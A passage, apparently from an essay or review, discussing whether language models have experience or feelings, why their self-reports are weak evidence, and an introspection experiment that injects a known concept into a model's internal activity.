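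The premise they share, that language models have no experience, is also open to question. There is no agreed test for experience, and a person who thinks that experience depends only on how a system is organised can't rule out that some model has it. On that view, we can't use language models to settle whether understanding needs experience. Even if we knew that they had no experience, they also lack a childhood, hunger and usually a body, and any of these differences might explain a failure to understand.

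Asking language models whether they have feelings doesn't help much. They learned to write from people who often describe their feelings, so we would expect them to do the same whether or not they had any. Further training by their developers can just as easily make them deny having feelings. Fenoglio describes a better experiment by Jack Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, who inserted the representation of a known concept into a model's internal activity and checked whether its reports about itself changed to match. They sometimes did, but very unreliably. This is evidence that some of the model's reports depend on its internal activity, which concerns access consciousness. The experiment doesn't test whether the model felt anything when the concept was inserted, because the result would be the same either way.
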